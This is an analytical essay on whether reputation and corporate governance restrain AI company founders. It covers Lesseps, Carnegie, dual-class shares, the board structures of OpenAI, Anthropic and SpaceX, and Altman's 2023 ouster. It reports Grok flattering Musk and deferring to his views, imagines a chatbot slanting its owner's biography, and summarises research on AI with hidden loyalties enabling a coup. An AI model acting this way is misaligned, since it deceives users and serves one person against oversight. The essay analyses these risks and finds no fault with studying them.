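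The Suez Canal crosses flat desert, so Lesseps had been able to dig it at sea level. He insisted on the same design for Panama, which has hills, violent floods and tropical diseases. At a congress in Paris in 1879, the engineer Adolphe Godin de Lépinay proposed using locks to lift ships over the high ground, much as the Americans later did. Lesseps had never seen Panama, but his plan won easily. By the time his company collapsed in 1889, about 22,000 people had died and hundreds of thousands of French investors had lost money.

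Lesseps had one of the best reputations in Europe to lose, but this didn't make him careful, because he was sure he would succeed. He had learned from Suez that he could ignore experts and be right. The fear of disgrace can stop leaders from doing things they expect to look bad. It does much less to stop overconfident ones, and founders of large companies seem to be unusually overconfident.

Investors made the problem worse by judging Ferdinand de Lesseps's Panama plan by his success at Suez, which was poor evidence about a very different place. The company also paid newspapers for favourable coverage. As a result, many investors learned how badly the work was going only after they had lost their money.

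The steelmaker Andrew Carnegie is a more favorable example of the love of a good name. In an 1889 essay, he argued that the rich should use their fortunes for the public during their lifetimes, and that a man who died rich would die disgraced. He gave away about $350 million before his death in 1919 and paid for more than 2,500 libraries. Towns usually had to promise to spend a tenth of his gift every year on running costs such as books and staff, which helped the libraries last.

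We can't be sure how much of this he did for his reputation. He believed in self-education, and as a working boy he had borrowed books from a rich man's private library. But he used the fear of disgrace to persuade other rich people to give, so he evidently thought it a strong motive.

Some of the harm fell on Carnegie's workers, many of whom worked 12-hour shifts that left them little time to read. In 1886 Carnegie published essays defending their right to form unions. Six years later, while he was in Scotland, his partner Henry Clay Frick locked union members out of the steelworks at Homestead, Pennsylvania, and brought in about 300 armed guards. At least ten people died in the fighting, and the union lost. Carnegie had written privately to Frick supporting a confrontation.

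Homestead badly damaged Carnegie's reputation, but only after the deaths, and the damage didn't bring back the union or raise wages. His concern for his name seems to have helped the people who used his libraries more than his steelworkers. Giving money away was visible and popular, while paying steelworkers more would have brought him much less fame.

### When the love of fame restrains people

The wish for fame can restrain a leader only if the audience can learn the truth, judges by sound standards and relies on a record the leader doesn't control. In a passage reproduced by Open Horizons, the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead wrote that wanting admiration is futile without "an audience fit to render it", and that people often destroy that audience for the sake of fame.

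Suppose a founder cares only about fame, and being first to build AGI would bring him 100 points of it. One of his systems has failed a safety test. If he hides the result, his chance of being first rises from 50% to 70%, which is worth 20 points on average. If the truth comes out, he loses 100 points, whether or not he was first. He will therefore hide the result if he thinks the chance of exposure is below 20%.

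A founder who cared twice as much about fame would have twice as much to gain from being first and twice as much to lose from exposure, so he too would hide the result if the chance of exposure was below 20%. His stronger love of fame would not make him more honest. It would help if he were tempted by money instead, because he would be risking fame for something he valued less.

The audience's standards matter just as much. If people admire winners so much that he would lose only 25 points from exposure, he will hide the result unless the chance of exposure is above 80%. And if he can lower that chance by destroying documents or silencing witnesses, even an audience with excellent standards may not deter him.

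Courts can't punish the dead, but a leader who cares strongly about their legacy may fear what historians will find in the archives a century later. Brockman showed a milder version of this fear in his private notes, where he worried that Musk could correctly call him dishonest.

Fear of a bad name in history does little to prevent the worst disasters. A founder who cared only about fame would think a rival's safe success, if it left him forgotten, no better than a catastrophe that killed everyone. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of the AI race, his enmity towards rivals would be 1, the level at which teams are most tempted to cut precautions. Probably nobody cares about fame alone, but the closer a founder comes to that, the less he values other people's survival for its own sake.

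### What Grok said about Musk

A founder whose AI answers questions for millions of people can influence what they learn about him. In 2025, users of Musk's social network, X, were already asking Grok, the chatbot from his company xAI, to settle their arguments, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's system prompt, the text a chatbot receives before each conversation, included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone, and that the company reversed it once people pointed it out. He said Musk "was not involved at any point" (Fortune, 2025).

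In July xAI admitted that its new model, Grok 4, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering. The company explained that when users asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said (quoted in Willison, 2025). xAI changed the prompt to tell Grok to rely on independent analysis.

Then in November Grok began telling users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, smarter than Albert Einstein and the greatest person in modern history, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*. Many of these posts later disappeared. Musk said people had manipulated Grok "by adversarial prompting into saying absurdly positive things about me", meaning they had worded their questions to trick it. But The Daily Beast (2025) found that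 many of the questions were open-ended. When Engadget asked xAI why the posts had gone, the company answered only, "Legacy Media Lies".

None of this shows that Musk asked for the praise. The July explanation suggests how it could have happened without him, since a model that tends to agree with its owner might also flatter him. Someone could also have trained Grok to flatter him. Engadget noted that the praise began around the time of a Grok update, which fits either explanation, and outsiders can't inspect the training to find out which is right.

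The praise didn't do Musk much good either, because a man can't get status from a machine he owns, and many users laughed at it. People also caught all three problems quickly, and xAI helped in February by letting users read Grok's instructions.

A less obvious bias would be much harder to catch. Suppose a student asks a chatbot for a short biography of its owner, and the answer describes his inventions and gifts to charity but leaves out a fatal accident at one of his factories. Every sentence is true, so the student has no reason to complain. Since most conversations with chatbots are private, thousands of people could get similar answers before anyone compared them.

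For now, a user who doubts Grok's account of Musk can ask ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which belong to his competitors. Those companies have no reason to flatter him, though they may have one to disparage him. This protection would weaken if one company got so far ahead that most people relied on its AI alone.

Rival chatbots also can't reveal what has never become public. Washington employed clerks to copy and organise his papers, and polished the wording of some early letters, according to Mount Vernon, the museum at his former home. But the people he wrote to kept many of the originals, and editors have gathered copies of more than 135,000 documents from collections around the world. The head of an AI company may write mainly to his own staff, on computers the company controls. Unless a court or an employee makes those messages public, historians may never be able to compare them with what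 he said in public.

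## Can anyone overrule or remove the founder of an AI company?

A founder who doesn't care what historians will write about him may still care about losing his job. At OpenAI and Anthropic, some people can, at least on paper, dismiss the chief executive. At SpaceX, no one can remove Musk from his job unless he votes for it himself.

### How founders keep control

In most companies, shareholders elect the directors, the directors choose the chief executive, and the chief executive hires everyone else. A founder can protect himself at each level. As chief executive, he makes the daily decisions and largely controls what the directors hear about them. If he also picks most of the directors, they are unlikely to oppose him. And if he holds most of the shareholders' votes, he can replace any directors who do.

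Founders normally lose votes as they sell shares to raise money, but dual-class shares let them avoid this. The company sells shares with one vote each to the public, while the founder and a few insiders keep shares that usually carry ten.

Suppose a company has 100 million shares. The founder owns 15 million, with ten votes each, and the public owns the other 85 million, with one vote each. The founder has 150 million of the 235 million votes, or about 64%, although he owns only 15% of the company. If the shares he sells lose their extra votes, he could reduce his stake to just over 9% of the company and still outvote everyone else combined.

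He would also bear little of the cost of his mistakes. If he made a decision that cost the company $10 billion, he would lose $1.5 billion and the other shareholders would lose $8.5 billion. A founder willing to pay $2 billion for the glory of being first to build AGI would think that loss worthwhile, and the other shareholders couldn't stop him.

It has become common for companies to list with more than one class of shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class. Across all industries, 41% of the companies that listed that year did, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

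### Do the extra votes do more harm as a company ages?

Dual-class shares have not obviously hurt investors in the first few years. Ritter found that technology companies with them beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders can demand extra votes only if investors badly want their shares, so the companies with dual-class shares may have done better because they were more promising to begin with.

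The advantage seems to fade with time. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that investors tend to value dual-class companies more highly than similar single-class ones when they list, but that the gap shrinks in the following years. In 2018 Robert Jackson, then a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, compared dual-class companies whose extra votes were permanent with those whose extra votes were set to expire. Seven or more years after listing, the companies with permanent extra votes traded at a significant discount to the others.

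This makes sense if a founder's skills matter most while a company is finding its product. Twenty years later the company may need different skills, but the founder still controls the votes. Founders who agree to an expiry date on their voting control may also differ from those who refuse one, so the date may not explain the whole gap.

However, share prices are a poor guide to safety. Investors could be happy with a founder who takes risks with other people's lives, as long as nothing goes wrong before they sell.

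### Who could dismiss the head of each company

| Company | Who runs it | Who could remove him | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | The board, whose members a nonprofit foundation appoints | Many directors serve on both the company's board and the foundation's |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | The board, most of whose members an independent trust elects | The founders and employees together may be able to overrule the trust |
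| Google DeepMind | Koray Kavukcuoglu | The management of Alphabet | None comparable |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | The board | Zuckerberg can vote the directors out |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | Holders of ten-vote shares | Musk owns nearly all of them |

Kavukcuoglu is the easiest to replace because the laboratory he runs is one division of a much larger company. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held most of Alphabet's votes between them, so they could settle a dispute over who runs the laboratory.

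Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but has about 60% of the votes, according to *Elon Musk's Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026). Meta's directors could dismiss him, but he could then vote them out at the next shareholders' meeting, so they need to persuade him if they disagree with him.

### Musk's votes and his pay

SpaceX, which now contains xAI, gives its founder even more protection. Before its shares went on sale in June 2026, Musk had 85.1% of the votes because he owned 93.6% of the shares that carry ten votes each, according to investingLive (2026). Those shares also elect most of the board. SpaceX told investors before the sale, in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that Musk would be able to control anything that needs shareholders' approval.

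Only the holders of SpaceX's ten-vote shares can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. In a letter reported by Fortune (2026), critics who oversee investment funds pointed out that "as a mathematical matter" he would have to vote to fire himself. SpaceX is also a "controlled company", which exempts it from the usual rule that most directors must be independent.

Musk seems to think he needs different amounts of control at different companies. Nobody can overturn him at SpaceX, where he now builds AI. But in early 2024 he wrote that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics without about 25% of its votes. He called that "Enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned." In 2017 he had told OpenAI's other founders that the same share was his minimum.

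SpaceX's board has also tied part of Elon Musk's pay to settling Mars. Fortune (2026) reports that it granted him one billion restricted shares, on top of roughly five billion worth about $700 billion at the expected listing price. To receive the whole grant, he must raise the company's market value to $7.5 trillion and establish a permanent colony of at least one million people on Mars. The award comes in 15 nearly equal parts, each tied to a market-value target, and he can earn further shares if SpaceX puts giant data centres in space (Fortune, 2026).

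Boards normally use such awards to make executives work harder. But somebody with $700 billion in shares probably doesn't need another $600 billion to care about Mars, especially as he may not live to see a million people there. The condition makes more sense as a public statement of what the company is for. The new shares also carry ten votes each, so the award would increase his voting power as well as his wealth.

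### Anthropic's two special shares

Anthropic has split control between two groups. One share, called Class T, belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial interest in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust elects and can remove a majority of the directors, currently four of seven.

The other, Class F, belongs to a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the votes on almost everything else shareholders decide, including the election of the other three directors. Anthropic warns people who buy its ordinary shares that they generally "will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

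Amodei can't use the Class F share alone. He and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, are two of the seven founders, so they need at least two others for a majority. If no majority of the founders agrees, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. For example, if the public splits 70% to 30% on a proposal, the founders' 50.1% splits the same way, and the public decides. The Class F share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

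The board hires and supervises the chief executive, so the trust's directors could dismiss Amodei on their own if all four of their seats were filled and a simple majority is enough. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that one of those seats had been empty since May and that Amodei could break ties on the board, except where he had a conflict of interest. He would presumably have a conflict in a vote about his own job, but the three remaining trust directors would still need a fourth director's vote to dismiss him.

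The trust's own independence is harder to judge. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees in October 2026 were Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. None of them depends on Anthropic for a career, but the founders helped to choose the first trustees, and trustees choose their successors. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, calling this reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

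Critics have long suspected that shareholders could get rid of the trust. AI Lab Watch complained before the listing that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders could still overrule the trust if the employees, who have their own special class of votes, agreed. Outside investors could not do so alone, which answers part of the complaint. But if the trust opposed Amodei, the result might depend on whom the employees supported.

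Anthropic's filing also denies the trust any authority over management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Frazier saw nothing in the prospectus that requires managers to let the board decide whether to release a dangerous model. The trustees can choose the people who supervise Amodei, but they may therefore learn about a bad decision only after he has made it.

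### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's nonprofit foundation holds 26% of the company's shares, but it alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. Delaware's attorney general insisted on these powers when OpenAI restructured in October 2025 (Delaware News, 2025). The agreement signed by the California Attorney General (2025) gives the foundation the same powers for as long as it keeps its special class of shares.

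The foundation also has a safety committee that can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, even one that passes the company's own safety tests. On safety and security matters, the company's directors are not allowed to consider shareholders' financial interests, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

The foundation's main weakness is that many of its directors also sit on the company's board. A director might approve a product that should bring in $20 billion, then have to decide the next day, as a member of the foundation, whether the company's board was reckless. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law expert, told Stokel-Walker that in such a position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has partly addressed this. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined the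 foundation's board in September 2026, can attend the company's board meetings but not vote.

Altman, or someone designated in his place, ordinarily makes the final decision about whether a model is safe enough to release. An internal group of advisers assesses the risks first, but it can only make recommendations. The committee must therefore notice a problem and step in.

### Five days in November 2023

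OpenAI's board has tried once to remove co-founder Sam Altman. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed him, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, but it gave no examples. The directors were in a very strong legal position because their nonprofit still controlled the company and no investor had the right to overrule them.

More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. Altman got his job back four days after losing it, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving.

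The public learned much more about the directors' reasons at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in 2026. The Associated Press's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout* (2026) reports that Sutskever confirmed writing a memo to the board in 2023 in which he accused Altman of setting executives against one another and of a "consistent pattern of lying". Helen Toner, one of the directors, testified that Sutskever had first come to her with his concerns. She said the reason was "a pattern of behavior" to do with Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight, rather than any single cause.

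Sutskever's memo deserves weight because he had worked with Altman for eight years and was turning against a powerful partner. But he took part in the dismissal and later said he regretted it. His regret could mean that he had misjudged Altman or that he hadn't foreseen the damage to the company.

Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that Musk's lawyers also attacked Altman's honesty using testimony from Mira Murati, the former OpenAI chief technology officer who briefly replaced him. Her best-known contribution was a text message she sent while Altman was out of office. He asked her whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad." The message is evidence of how the crisis was going, not of whether he had lied.

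Altman rejected the accusations, telling the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." The jury never had to decide whether to believe him. Musk's lawyers also asked about OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman has a financial stake, including the fusion company Helion. A founder can have such interests without acting dishonestly, but directors can only manage the conflict if he fully discloses it to them.

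Altman's defenders can also point to an outside review by WilmerHale, a law firm hired by OpenAI's new board. It concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted because its trust in Altman had broken down, not because of worries about product safety. WilmerHale thought that the directors were entitled to dismiss him but that his conduct didn't require it. It also criticised them for acting hastily and giving him no chance to respond. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders can't tell what the lawyers thought of the specific accusations.

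Farrow and Marantz re-examined the same events in a *New Yorker* investigation published in April 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, former insiders and board-level figures told them Altman was deceptive and manipulative, and some thought he was too untrustworthy to oversee AGI. Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026) credits Altman for giving the reporters numerous interviews. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, a radio discussion of the article, the host said the reporters see Altman's dismissal as a key to understanding his leadership.

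The public has more evidence about Altman's honesty than about that of most chief executives. Several people who worked closely with him made similar complaints, some of them in writing before the quarrel became public. But they talked to one another before they acted, so their complaints are not fully independent.

### Why the board lost

The directors could fire Altman, but they couldn't make anyone work for his replacement. They also gave the staff almost no reason to accept the decision. An engineer who had never had a problem with Altman heard a vague accusation from people she hardly knew.

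She also had money at stake. Investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. If her colleagues stayed, she could safely stay too. But if she expected most of them to leave, it made sense to sign the letter whatever she thought of Altman, because her shares would soon be worth very little unless the board gave in. Once several hundred people had signed, the rest had more reason to. The letter is therefore strong evidence that the staff wanted the crisis to end, but weaker evidence that they thought Altman was honest.

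A better-prepared board might have won. It could have collected evidence, told its largest investor in advance, lined up a successor the staff respected and published its reasons on the first day. Founders cannot always rally their employees, either. Wasserman found that boards often dismiss founders from ordinary start-ups.

OpenAI's foundation now has clearer legal powers than the 2023 board had, under agreements that two attorneys general can enforce. But the old board already had enough legal power to dismiss Altman. It couldn't keep him out because it lacked support, which an agreement can't provide.

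### Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia

Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, and is its chief executive. He owns only a few per cent of the company, and his shares carry no extra votes. Other shareholders can therefore outvote him when they elect the board, and the board can remove him as chief executive.

In *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026), NPR reported that the board had cited information from the US government and said Huang's return posed no risk to national security. Huang disputes that the person was a Chinese agent. He told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he was sorry for falling short of the company's standards.

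Neither Altman nor Huang needed a majority of the votes to return. A founder who seems irreplaceable to staff, investors or a government has protection that isn't written into any company's rules. Unlike Altman's case, Huang's didn't concern honesty towards a board, and nobody has shown that his return was a mistake. Outsiders also can't tell how much the president's support mattered.

### If a founder no longer needed his staff

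In 2023 OpenAI's staff used their power to bring Altman back, but they could also use it to stop a founder. If he had ordered something that horrified them, 700 resignations would have made the order very hard to carry out.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove people's power to stop a leader by refusing to help. People who seize power illegally have always needed help from others, such as soldiers, officials and technicians. A leader whose AI systems could do their work would no longer have to persuade them. This could happen in a government or a company.

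Davidson and colleagues are most worried about three situations. AI systems might be openly loyal to the person at the top rather than to the institution. Someone might build a loyalty into them that users and inspectors don't know about. Or a small group might have sole access to the most powerful systems, so that nobody else could resist the group.

They propose safeguards against these dangers. Developers should design AI to obey the law and refuse to help anyone take power illegally. Independent experts should check models for hidden loyalties. Companies should tell several outside bodies what their systems can do, and no single person should be able to direct the most powerful systems without others knowing. Governments should avoid depending on one supplier for the AI they use in sensitive work.

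The argument depends on AI becoming able to replace nearly everyone whose cooperation a leader needs. A coup also requires people to accept the new ruler afterwards, and AI cannot do that for them. As long as several companies have systems of similar strength, nobody has exclusive access to the best ones. The danger would grow if one company pulled far ahead, or if the same person also controlled its rivals' systems.

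Replacing staff with AI could strengthen either the founder or the board, depending on whose orders the AI follows. If AI systems had done nearly all of OpenAI's work in 2023 and followed the board's orders, the directors could have dismissed Altman without worrying about a walkout. But the directors might have been unable to enforce their decision if the systems had obeyed only Altman. A board that wants to keep its power should therefore settle in advance whose instructions the company's AI will follow when the directors and the chief executive disagree.

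Altman, who heads one of the companies that could gain control over AI, has expressed a similar fear. *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026) describes an interview in which he warned that a handful of companies or people might end up controlling AI and leave everyone else without a voice.

### The case for letting founders keep control

A founder with secure control can be patient without risking removal. Suppose the head of an AI company wants to delay a profitable model for three months because its safety tests look odd, and the share price falls by a fifth. Unless the founder has most of the votes, investors who care only about the price could elect new directors, who would appoint someone willing to release the model at once.

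Anthropic has made a similar case for itself. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders' extra votes were meant to help insulate them from shareholders. Anthropic calls its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in its filing, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Once most of the founders have left, the company will elect only about a third of its directors each year, so a hostile investor could not quickly take over the board.

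This argument works only if the founder cares more about safety than the investors do. Anthropic's founders have financial reasons to want growth as well. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth almost $20 billion at the $83 a share that buyers paid when the company went public (Anthropic 2026). They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would still leave each with about $4 billion. After reading the filing, Mowshowitz thought the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, although a month later it delayed its next model.

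A company can also protect its founder from investors while still letting independent directors overrule him. Suppose that 70% of founders would resist pressure to release a dangerous model, 30% would be keen to release it, and investors would always demand it. Giving founders full control would prevent 70% of these releases. If independent directors could also stop half of the reckless founders, the figure would rise to 85%.

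Anthropic attempts this combination with a structure that lets its founders outvote investors but not choose most of the board. Musk's votes at SpaceX protect him from both investors and directors. That may do no harm if he judges safety well, but if he doesn't, the other shareholders and the public can't correct him.

Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors to handle board nominations. As a controlled company, Anthropic is exempt, and it has put Daniela Amodei on the committee that handles them, which weakens the separation.

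### Checks from outside the company

Courts, regulators and attorneys general can restrain a founder whom nobody inside the company can dismiss. The attorneys general of Delaware and California used their authority over charities to secure the powers of OpenAI's foundation. They had that authority only because OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and they have no similar authority over Meta or SpaceX.

Somebody also has to check that a company keeps such promises. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, reviewed the agreements in September. It noted that OpenAI would soon have to publish its first report on how it was carrying them out, and listed what the report should contain. Without such information, even the official overseers can do little. As Aprill told Stokel-Walker, it is hard to know how well a company is governed when the law requires it to publish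 so little.

Congress has not yet created a general check on AI companies. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three main proposals before Congress in early December 2026, none of which had become law. All three would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department that could block a dangerous model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced system. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies.

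A regulator with these powers could examine the model and block its release. It wouldn't need to know whether the founder was greedy or vain, and his voting shares wouldn't let him overrule its decision.

But such a regulator could also abuse its power. A president could pressure it to hold back a company whose head had criticised him, or to approve a dangerous system from a friend's company. A government with exclusive access to the best AI might also use it against its opponents. Davidson and colleagues worry about heads of state as much as about company executives.

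Altman has a related worry, that people frightened of AI may be willing to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety" and so hand control to a few people. Wheatley thinks Altman was referring to Amodei, who wants governments to be able to block dangerous systems. Altman's company would have to obey such rules, so he has an interest in opposing them, but the history of emergency powers gives his worry some support.

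The danger is smaller if nobody in government can act alone or in secret. Congress could require the regulator to publish its reasons for blocking or approving a model, and let companies and members of the public challenge its decisions in court. It could also protect the regulator's head from dismissal without good cause, though the courts may not allow this. Both the founder and the president would then have to satisfy people they can't fire.
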